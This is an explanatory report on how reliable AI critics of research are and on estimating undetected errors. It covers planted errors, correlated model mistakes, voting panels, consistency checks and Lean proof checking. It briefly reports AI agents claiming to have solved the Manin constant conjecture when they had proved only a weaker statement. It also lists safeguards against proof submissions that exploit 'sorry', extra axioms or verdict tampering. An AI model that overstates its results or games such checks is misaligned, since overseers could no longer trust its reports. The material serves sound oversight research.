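To check real papers, the developers ran OSVerify on a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. This setup found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems in their fields, such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and the quantum geometric Langlands program. According to *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed.

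This is good evidence that a critic can find real errors in research that few people can read. It is weaker evidence of how often the critic is wrong, because the developers don't report how many other objections it raised or how many of those the experts rejected. No one knows how many errors it missed, either. Both accounts of the review come from people who built the system.

The eleven papers also weren't a random sample, and the most ambitious papers may well have more errors than the rest. If the sample had been random, finding mistakes in all eleven would suggest, with 95% confidence, that at least three quarters of OpenAI's manuscripts contain a mistake.

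The same developers used OSVerify on papers by human mathematicians, including some already published in leading journals, and the mathematicians revised their work in response. Liu also reports that OSVerify found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture after twelve other AI reviews had found none.

According to Liu, reviewing a paper takes one to five hours. At five hours each, the 719 manuscripts left in the October release would take about 3,600 hours, and many reviews could run at once. Finding experts to rule on the objections would be slower.

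### Minor and fatal errors

A mistake can be real and nontrivial and still leave the main result standing, as in all eleven preprints. Researchers draw the line between minor and fatal errors in different places. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of advanced proofs with expert notes, separates fatal from recoverable errors, while other tests use other labels:

| Source | Lesser errors | Worst errors |
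|---|---|---|
| *AdvancedMathBench* | Recoverable: a local defect that does not necessarily invalidate the proof | Fatal: the proof as a whole becomes invalid |
| *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* | Minor: real, but the solution stands | Substantial: the solution is invalid |
| *K2-Horizon* | Minor: a short, routine repair is enough. Moderate: the repair takes a contained new argument or slightly weakens a claim | Serious: the repair takes an essentially new proof or a major loss, or nobody knows one |

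Suppose a proof applies a lemma whose conditions are not met, and half a page of new argument would fix it. This is a moderate error on the *K2-Horizon* scale. OSVerify could rate it minor or substantial, depending on whether its instructions ask for a complete proof or an expert's sketch. So a critic's severity label is useful only to someone who knows which scale it follows.

Even the best models often misjudge how serious an error is. *K2-Horizon* includes MathErrataBench, a test of how well models find errors in 200 real mathematics preprints, most of them in numerical analysis. Its 717 known errors come mainly from corrections the papers' authors made later. GPT-6 Astra found 77% of them, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. But it gave both the correct severity and the correct kind of claim for only 42%.

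GPT-6 Astra caught 77% of the known errors, but the papers have between three and four each on average, and it found all of them in only 46% of the papers. It found and correctly described all of them in only 12%.

The average model found 53% of broken proof steps but only 35% of overclaims in the text, such as a claim of faster convergence than the analysis proves. Proof assistants also miss these overclaims, because they check only the formal statement.

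MathErrataBench doesn't penalise extra objections, which helps a model that raises many. GPT-6 Astra made about 15 per paper, and the other models made between two and seven. That comes to some 3,000 objections, of which about 550 matched a known error. Some of the remaining objections may point to real errors that the authors never corrected, and some are surely false alarms, but nobody has sorted them.

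### Counting false objections

How reliable a critic's objections appear depends heavily on who judges them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 test on 83 published papers with serious known errors, found that the best model caught 21% of the errors, but the test counted only 6% of its objections as correct. Later that year, *To Err Is Human* used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI papers. Human experts reviewed 316 of its objections and confirmed 263, or 83%. The difference probably comes partly from the models and the kinds of error, and partly from having experts judge each objection.

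Another approach is to put errors into real papers and also give the critic an unaltered copy of each. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did this with 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They planted 357 errors in mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant forms. Mathematical errors, for example, ranged from a flipped sign on a small term to an equation whose units make no sense.

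Researchers tested twelve AI reviewers, including their own, Skepthical, which uses several models and has to fetch cited papers and check calculations with software. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 71% of the planted errors, while GPT-5.5 with long instructions caught 61%. In machine learning, Skepthical caught 77% and GPT-5.5 with long instructions caught 81%.

Fetching the cited papers made a large difference in astrophysics, where Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code, a coding agent and one of the other systems, could have fetched the papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, Skepthical had no such lead.

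Instructions mattered as much as tools. Claude Code caught 29% of the errors in astrophysics when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61% when given long instructions with the same model and tools.

On the unaltered astrophysics papers, Skepthical raised 106 objections, of which the judges found only three clearly false. Many of the rest pointed to real problems, since a paper without planted errors can still contain other errors. Zubeldia and colleagues call the share of objections that are false (here 2.8%) the "false-positive rate". This differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that a critic wrongly flags. If, for illustration, each of the 15 papers contained 200 correct statements that a critic could check, three false objections would give a false alarm rate of 0.1% per statement.

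Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, the judges found 30% of these objections false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Models did most of the judging, though software checked the mathematics and the numbers. A person checked the results for only one paper, and checked only whether the critics had found the planted errors.

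### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A critic can correctly reject a piece of work while naming something that isn't wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested for this with long answers on medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. Experts had marked what was wrong with each flawed answer. Models from 2024 and 2025 had to say whether an answer was flawed and then name the error.

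On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed answers from correct ones, but worse at naming the errors. Judged only by their verdicts, the three would have seemed equally useful as critics.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion about whether a program worked, but for faulty reasons. The best model identified what was wrong in 40% of them, and human programmers did so in 26%. A wrong conclusion would have been a clue that an earlier step was wrong, but these conclusions were right. A flawed proof of a true theorem may be hard to check for the same reason, since calculating examples will not expose the faulty step.

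Not every mismatch with the experts is a mistake by the critic. On the science questions, the model o3 agreed with the experts about the first error 79% of the time, even when the researchers gave it the correct solution next to the flawed one. The best model that saw only the flawed solution agreed 69% of the time.

### Requiring an explanation of every step

Another way to locate an error is to try to fill in the details of each step and see where that fails. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built an agent that does this. For every step, the agent writes out a longer derivation and lists what it takes from the proof and what it takes from elsewhere. It may use an outside theorem only if it can prove the theorem or cite a precise source. If it finds an apparent error, it checks again before rejecting the proof. A proof passes only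 if the agent can complete every step.

Sun tested this on 21 proofs of problems from First Proof's first round, 10 of them flawed and 11 valid. To count as caught, a flawed proof had to fail for a fault in the right place. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on the whole proof | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Codex 5.4 on the whole proof | 8 | 3.7 |
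| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 2 |
| Agent that explains every step | 10 | 3 |

The agent caught one more flawed proof than sentence-by-sentence checking did but also rejected one more valid one, so both methods were right on 18 of the 21. With so few proofs, these differences could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another model, judged all 21 correctly when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had learned about the problems from online discussions.

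The agent's three false alarms came from assumptions that specialists take for granted. One valid proof dealt with a group that researchers in the field assume to be linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Without this assumption, the agent could not complete a step, so it rejected the proof.

### When the work is beyond the critic

OSVerify's developers deliberately used weak models in their benchmark tests, to imitate problems that a critic can't reliably solve. The catch rate was lowest on the research-level First Proof solutions. Raising the cap on false alarms from 5% to 10% there increased the catch rate with the trained validator only from 62.3% to 62.7%. In most of the flawed proofs that were still missed, the proposer had probably not named the fatal error, and a lower cutoff only lets more of the objections it did raise count.

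Training the validator raised its catch rate from 70% to 90% on the Putnam solutions, but only from 58% to 62% on First Proof. The training labels came from a model that could see reference answers to solved problems. Nobody has such answers for open problems, so a critic has to rely on what it learned from easier ones.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that on problem 10 of First Proof's second round, a critic that remembered the earlier drafts accepted an incomplete proof at seven different points. Each time, a critic with no memory of the earlier work rejected it. Repeated attempts are risky even when the critic has no memory of earlier drafts. If a critic wrongly accepts 10% of bad drafts, independently each time, it has a 52% chance of accepting at least one of seven bad drafts.

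A fresh critic still made mistakes. On problem 3, at every stage, it rejected a proof that the human referees later judged correct apart from minor revisions. On problem 8, it accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim missing from the references it cited. GPT-5.5 Pro partly identified the weak point when the researchers later gave it that proof, but it asked only for minor revisions. A user who relied on that severity label would have accepted the proof.

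### Who decides whether an objection is right

Naming an error makes it easier to confirm only if the reader knows enough to judge it. Suppose a critic objects that a proof assumes a group is linear without saying so. A specialist who knows this assumption is conventional can dismiss the objection at once, but a reader from another field can't tell whether the proof is missing a condition or the critic doesn't know the convention.

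Some objections can be settled without such a person. Software can test a claim that two numbers are inconsistent or that an equation has mismatched units, as Skepthical does. Anyone can look up whether a cited paper contains a particular theorem, though an expert may be needed to tell whether the theorem applies. Critics could be more useful if people asked them to turn each objection into a calculation, a counterexample or a passage to look up.

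If that isn't possible, another model can decide whether the objection is correct, as OSVerify's validator does, but someone then needs to know how reliable that model is on work this difficult. If the model that wrote the work can reply to the critic, the method becomes closer to debate, in which two models argue before a judge.

Human experts are not always reliable either. In *FindTheFlaws*, a single clinician named the same error as the reference notes in 34% of flawed medical answers, and the best model did so in 80%. The notes drew on the views of several clinicians, so Recchia and colleagues think a group might have done better. Letting one clinician overrule the critic would probably discard many correct objections.

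Someone who can't judge an objection may still be able to decide whether to investigate it. If investigating a false objection wastes one day and ignoring a real error loses ten, investigating is worthwhile when the objection has more than a one in eleven chance of being right. Even the mathematical objections in machine learning would exceed that threshold, if the judges were right that about a third of them were not false. But that rate comes from papers whose errors somebody could check, and it may be lower for work that is too hard for both the critic and the judge.

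Rewarding a critic whenever people accept its objections can also make it more convincing without making it more accurate, as with other models trained on approval. To measure its accuracy, developers need to test it on errors whose locations they already know.

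## Estimating the errors that nobody has found

If a critic finds 36 errors in a long manuscript and the people responsible fix them all, they still need to know how many are left. They can estimate this by checking a random sample, planting errors of their own, or comparing what two checkers found. Each method relies on an assumption about what the checkers miss, and the estimate is usually too low when that assumption is wrong.

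### Checking a random sample

If reviewers check 300 items drawn at random from a large batch and find no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1%. If 1% of the batch were wrong, only about one such sample in twenty would contain no errors:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

When a sample of 300 items contains no errors, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of items, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 items without an error.

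The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only half, a batch with 2% errors is as likely to produce a clean report as a batch with 1% errors and perfect reviewers, so the bound doubles from 1% to 2%. If they catch one error in ten, the bound rises to 10%.

False alarms can distort the estimate even more when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers with an 80% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate reject 12% of a sample. The error rate is then (12 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 2.9%. If their false alarm rate is really 11%, the same calculation gives 1.4%. Experts can avoid this problem by rechecking every rejected item, if they can tell which rejections were right.

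*A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) describes the problem as a chicken-and-egg paradox, because extrapolating from a perfectly cleaned sample requires somebody who can clean it perfectly. It proposes looking instead at how quickly the number of new errors falls with each pass over the data. If successive passes find 40, 20 and 10 new errors, and the number keeps halving, all later passes together will find another 10. But the passes would find the same numbers if the data also contained 50 errors that none of the people checking it could recognise.

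The sample also has to be random. Reviewers who start with the most suspicious items will catch more errors, but they can't assume that the rest of the batch has the same error rate. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relationship:

error rate among unreviewed items = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors in the reviewed items) / (1 − share of items reviewed).

If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the 200 most suspicious answers include 60% of the errors, 20 errors remain among the other 800, a rate of 2.5%. Reviewers need the overall error rate to estimate how many errors remain, so they should spend some time checking a random sample of items not marked as suspicious. Because errors cluster, they should also spread the sample widely. Checking 300 steps from three proofs gives much weaker evidence about a large batch than checking one step from each of 300 proofs.

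### Planting errors

If a checker catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated catch rate is 80%. If it also finds 24 real errors in the same work, there are probably about 24 / 0.8 = 30 in total, of which six remain.

With only 50 planted errors, chance alone means the true catch rate could be between about 66% and 90%, and the total number of real errors between 27 and 36. A more serious problem is that the real errors may be harder to notice than the planted ones. If the checker catches only 40% of the real errors, there are 60 of them, and 36 remain unfound instead of six. Planting more errors of the same kind won't reveal this difference.

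In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools look for them. The first set of errors was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them. Litvak then made the test harder, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. The catch rates therefore depend heavily on which errors Litvak chose to plant.

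The best system, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements about pre-registration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them.

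Combining different systems found many more errors, while running the same general model three times found no additional ones. But the systems' misses overlapped more than chance would produce. Five systems from five different companies caught 71, 60, 57, 42 and 30 of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, about two errors would have escaped all five (100 × 0.29 × 0.40 × 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.70), whereas at least seven did.

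Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody has sorted the other comments into real problems and false alarms. A model also scored the results, and Litvak spot-checked the scores. Litvak, who designed the test with Claude, warns that some of the planted errors may be faulty and says nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

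One way to make them more comparable is to estimate each kind of error separately. Suppose a checker catches 80% of planted arithmetic errors but only 10% of planted omissions, and then finds 20 real arithmetic errors and three real omissions. The estimated totals are 25 arithmetic errors and 30 omissions. By these estimates, 27 of the 32 undiscovered errors are omissions. Litvak suggests this correction but points out that it fails for errors that no system can catch, because a checker with a catch rate of zero will find none of them, however many there are.

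### Comparing two checkers

The two-checker estimate doesn't need planted errors. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who devised it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl.

Suppose one checker finds 30 errors, another finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second checker found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all errors, its 24 discoveries imply a total of

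30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together the two checkers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain.

The estimate assumes that the second checker is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the first checker found it. This is often false, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. If the manuscript also contains 20 errors that neither checker can recognise, the first will still find 30 errors and the second 24, with 18 in common. The estimate will be 40, but the true total will be 60, and the checkers will have missed 24 errors instead of four.

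The estimate can be almost as bad when checkers can find the hard errors but rarely do. Suppose there are 60 errors, half easy and half hard, and two checkers each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 30 errors and 24.6 of these are the same, which gives an estimated total of about 37. Together they have found about 35, so the estimate implies that one or two remain, but about 25 do.

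If the checkers specialise in different things, the estimate will instead be too high. A checker who looks mainly at formulas and another who looks mainly at references will find few of the same errors. False alarms can also inflate the estimate. Suppose that six of the first checker's 30 objections and six of the second's 24 are wrong, and that none of these are shared. Removing them leaves 24 and 18 real discoveries, with 18 in common, and lowers the estimated total from 40 to 24. Somebody therefore has to confirm the objections before counting them.

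Even with independent checkers and confirmed errors, the usual formulas can mislead when numbers are small. Webster and Kemp found that widely used versions often give estimates that are too low. Recording which errors both checkers found is still worthwhile. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops a method for inspectors who kept only their separate totals, and notes that data on the defects they both found should make estimates more precise.

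### Twelve checks of one proof

The proof of the Manin constant conjecture shows that repeated AI checks can add little. The conjecture, open for more than 50 years, states that a number attached to certain elliptic curves is always 1 or −1. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) describe in *On The Manin Constant* how they proved it with AI models in October 2026.

On their first attempt, the agents reported that they had solved the conjecture, but the mathematicians found that the agents had proved only a weaker statement. After the models produced a full proof, Chi ran twelve separate checks on it using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake.

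Liu then checked the draft with OSVerify. It found a false claim about the coefficients of a power series, which affected three places in the proof, and suggested a fix. This run used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the GPT-6 Astra used in some of the twelve checks. A later run on GPT-6 Astra found nothing further.

If each of the twelve checks had independently had a 50% chance of finding the mistake, all twelve would have missed it only once in 4,096 cases. For twelve misses to be even 5% likely, each check's chance could be no more than about 22%. The checks may have been weak in general, or these models may usually overlook this kind of mistake. One error isn't enough to tell which, but either way the twelve passes were much weaker evidence than they appeared.

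This is only one case, and Liu helped to develop OSVerify, so it doesn't show how often OSVerify finds what other checks miss. Agreement between AI-written proofs also shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because systems that arrive at the same good idea may make the same mistake too. Chi and colleagues report that another AI system, given only the statement of the conjecture, produced essentially the same proof.

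### How similar models' mistakes are

Correlated errors are mistakes or oversights that two systems share more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

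Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two to seven percentage points. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate checker from another company may therefore be less independent of the model it checks than the checker it replaces.

Agreement on wrong answers doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question. A measure of that has to allow for accuracy, because two good models will often both be right. If each is right 90% of the time, independently, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, a total of 82%. If the actual total is 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance:

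(91 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure into CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. A score of zero means the models are as similar as independent models of the same accuracy would be. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones scored higher, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

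Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since the similar models were often more accurate. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

Those studies used multiple-choice questions and outdated models, but newer work has found the same problem. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

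A correlation of this kind can make a two-checker estimate of the remaining errors far too low. Suppose a batch contains 100 errors, two checkers each catch 70, and the correlation between their catches is 0.4. On average, about 57 errors are caught by both checkers, instead of the 49 expected if their catches were independent. This gives an estimated total of 86 errors. The checkers have found 83 different errors between them, so the estimate implies that three remain, when the true number is 17.

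### Voting among checkers

Voting works well when checkers make independent mistakes. The next table takes five checkers, each with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Who decides | Errors caught | Correct items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 80% | 5% |
| Majority of five independent checkers | 94% | 0.1% |
| Any one of five independent checkers | 99.97% | 23% |
| Five checkers that always agree, under either rule | 80% | 5% |

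Real panels of models fall between the independent and identical cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

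9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent voters. People also disagreed on many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

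Repeated answers from a single model are worth even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for different models. At 0.91, 30 answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. The answer key contained some mistakes, which would make models appear to share errors, but removing the suspect questions changed the shared error only slightly.

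A majority vote often does no better than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found this with 15 models, and Kohli found it on three sets of questions:

| Task | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| The same task with other sentences | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits better | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
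| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because identifying the best model required the correct answers. On the first task, the models averaged about 68%, so voting beat picking a model at random. On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

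Choosing among the models' answers cannot help when every answer is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted a rate of 2.3%.

Chen also proved that such correlations can't determine how often all the models fail. For example, three checkers might each miss 20 of 40 errors, with any two of them both missing 10. All three may miss the same 10 errors, while each misses another 10 that the other two catch. Or each pair may miss a different 10 that the third checker catches, while all three catch the last 10. The figures for individual checkers and pairs are the same in both cases, but 10 errors remain in the first and none in the second.

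These results support the warning in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence. The same concern applies to safety assessments built on evidence from similar models. Pooling different checkers can still help find errors, as it did in Litvak's test, but it is a mistake to treat each checker's approval as separate evidence that no errors remain.

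### Answers that must agree

Reviewers can sometimes prove that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer, by asking it related questions whose answers must agree. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup, it can't sensibly give the team a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of the forecasts must be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

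Chess is a useful test because programs play far better than any human, so people can't reliably judge a single move. But even a beginner knows that swapping the two sides' positions shouldn't change who is winning. A program's rating of a position should also stay about the same after it plays the move it rates best. One study tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In about 0.03% of 400,000 positions, the rating changed by more than 0.5 after that move. In one of them, the program's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after its recommended move, which was a blunder.

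Allowing the program eight times as much search reduced these failures by a factor of between three and seven. Deliberately searching for contradictory positions found up to nine times as many as random testing. Consistency checks are therefore good at finding faults, but the number found depends on how hard someone looks, so a rate from a deliberate search can't serve as an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

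Comparing answers in separate pairs gives a minimum number of errors. If reviewers ask 1,000 pairs of questions, with no question in more than one pair, and the two answers contradict each other in 30 pairs, at least 30 of the 2,000 answers are wrong. The other 1,970 could all be right, or they could include hundreds of errors that caused no contradiction.

Disagreements between graders also give a minimum number of errors. If two graders answer 25 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 15, they have made at least 15 errors between them, because one of them must be wrong each time. At least one grader has therefore made eight or more errors and can't be more than 68% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm that needs no answer key. Two graders who always agree will never set it off, even if they are always wrong. *Logical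 Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) adds that logic alone can't establish whether a question has a correct answer.

Many errors are consistent. Zhang and colleagues reworded financial questions, translated them, reordered the options and made other changes that should not have affected whether the model answered correctly. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across these changes. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

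Consistency was still a useful signal. About 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the consistent ones. Reviewing only the inconsistent answers would have covered a tenth of all answers and 40% of the errors. But trusting the consistent answers would have meant accepting most of the errors, and asking again would have exposed few of them.

Perfectly consistent answers can also be uninformative or wrong. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tests whether the probabilities a model gives to a claim being true and being false add up to 100%. A model that gives 50% to both for every claim passes this test, and so can one that gives a false claim a high probability of being true.

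Failing a consistency test doesn't necessarily mean the original answer was wrong either. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of questions in ordinary propositional logic, but only 50% of questions with nested negations ("it is not the case that X is not Y"). Some contradictions therefore arise because the model misreads the second question. Reviewers can reduce this problem by keeping the reworded questions simple.

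### When nobody can judge a sampled item

Random sampling stops working when no checker can judge the items. A reviewer who can't recognise any errors has a catch rate of zero, so if they find none in 300 items, the error rate could still be anywhere from zero to 100%. A larger sample doesn't help. Sampling becomes useful again only if the correct answers become known later, as they do for forecasts, or if the items can be checked mechanically.

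The two-checker estimate fails too, because nobody can confirm which objections are real. Counting only the objections that both checkers raise doesn't solve this, because both checkers may misunderstand the subject in the same way, just as both may miss the same error.

Planting errors can still reveal something about a checker. Someone can reverse an inequality in a proof without understanding the whole argument, then see whether the checker notices. The altered step is usually wrong if the original was right. But nobody can tell how the planted errors compare with the real ones, or how many of the checker's other objections are correct, so a checker that catches every planted error may still miss the errors that matter. The test is more useful for exposing bad checkers, since one that misses most of the simple planted errors probably can't be trusted with subtle real ones.

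Consistency checks depend least on people's ability to judge the work, because people only need to know that two answers must agree. The checks can show that at least 30 of 2,000 answers are wrong even when nobody can tell which ones. But they don't put an upper limit on the number of errors, so they can justify rejecting a system but not accepting it.

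## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

A proof assistant can sometimes justify accepting work that nobody can follow, but someone still has to check that the theorem, as written in Lean's formal language, is the one people meant.

### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematician or a model first writes the theorem as a formal statement in Lean, using definitions that are also written in Lean. Most of these definitions usually come from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that its community reviews. A proof is an object that Lean can check against the statement. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

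People and models rarely write out a complete formal proof. They write short instructions, such as "simplify this", which Lean's larger programs expand into a complete proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each step against a fixed set of rules. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it makes no difference whether the proof came from an expert, a buggy program or a lucky guess.

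A Lean file can compile without errors even when its theorem is unproved. The simplest way to skip a proof is to write "sorry" in its place. A user can also declare the theorem itself to be an axiom, which needs no proof. Lean has three standard axioms. Roughly, they let a user treat equivalent statements as equal, merge objects linked by a given relation, and choose an element from any nonempty collection.

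FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark that accepts only Lean proofs, has to guard against models that exploit these gaps. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It compares each submission with a trusted copy of the formal statement:

| Possible gap | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| A "sorry" or an extra axiom | Allow only the three standard axioms |
| A theorem that merely resembles the right one | Require an identical statement |
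| A changed definition that makes the theorem trivial | Require identical definitions |
| Code that bypasses the kernel | Run the whole proof through the kernel again |
| Code that tampers with the verdict | Compile the submission in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer |

Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox and their own copies of the statements. An AI system wrote 18 of the 68 statements, and Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, reviewed each of those 18 himself.

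### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal one it stands for. Take the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. In other words:

for every whole number N ≥ 0, there is a p such that p > N *and* both p and p + 2 are prime.

Suppose that a model turns the first "and" into "if … then":

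for every whole number N ≥ 0, there is a p such that *if* p > N, *then* both p and p + 2 are prime.

The second version has a trivial proof. Take p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than N, the condition after "if" is false, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition is true. In Lean, this takes two lines:

```
theorem twin (N : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
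  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The only mistake is the arrow, which should be ∧, the symbol for "and". None of Comparator's safeguards would help if the trusted copy contained the same arrow, because the proof itself is correct. One way to notice the problem is to change the 2 to a 7. The same proof then "shows" that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by seven, when no such pair exists. (One of the two numbers would be even, so it would have to be 2, and 9 isn't prime.)

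Experts make subtler mistakes of this kind. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about how densely equal spheres can fill space. The proof shows that the density inside a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. The intended theorem has one constant *c* for all arrangements of spheres, but in the version Thomas Hales proved, *c* could depend on the arrangement. Both versions give the same limit for any single arrangement as *r* grows, but only the intended one guarantees a single radius beyond which the bound is within, say, 1% of that limit for every arrangement.

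### Which mistakes get through

A long formalisation contains hundreds of intermediate statements, and a model can misformalise any of them. Most of these mistakes show up without anyone looking for them, because the checker will reject any proof of a false statement, and a statement that is too weak will cause a later step to fail if that step needs the stronger version. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an AI formalisation of a result in quantum complexity theory whose main proof passed the checker only after repairs to the formal statements.

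No later step relies on the final statement, so none can expose an error in it. The checker will reject any proof of a false statement, but it can accept a proof of one that is weaker than intended. Most misformalisations that survive therefore make the theorem easier to prove.

This is a serious problem when models attempt many open problems at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 formal statements contain errors that make them easy to prove, and the other 950 are correct. If models prove 80% of the faulty statements and 2% of the correct ones, they produce 40 proofs of faulty statements and 19 of correct ones. About two thirds of the accepted proofs are then of faulty statements, even though only 5% of the statements were faulty.

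Something like this may have happened at Left to Solve, a website that lists 45,232 open problems and invites people to "point your agent" at one. Media reports on 1 December 2026 put the number solved at 2,616. According to Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, thousands of the proofs that passed the mechanical check still need human review, and many are already labeled as addressing the wrong question. DeMillo is a long-standing critic of machine-checked proof and gives no figure for "many", so his post is evidence that the problem exists but doesn't show how large it is.

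### How often formal statements are wrong

The best figures come from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). The team spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had it audited by Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Fable 5 again, in that order. The audits revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations (22%). For another seven papers, the formalisation was faithful but the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption.

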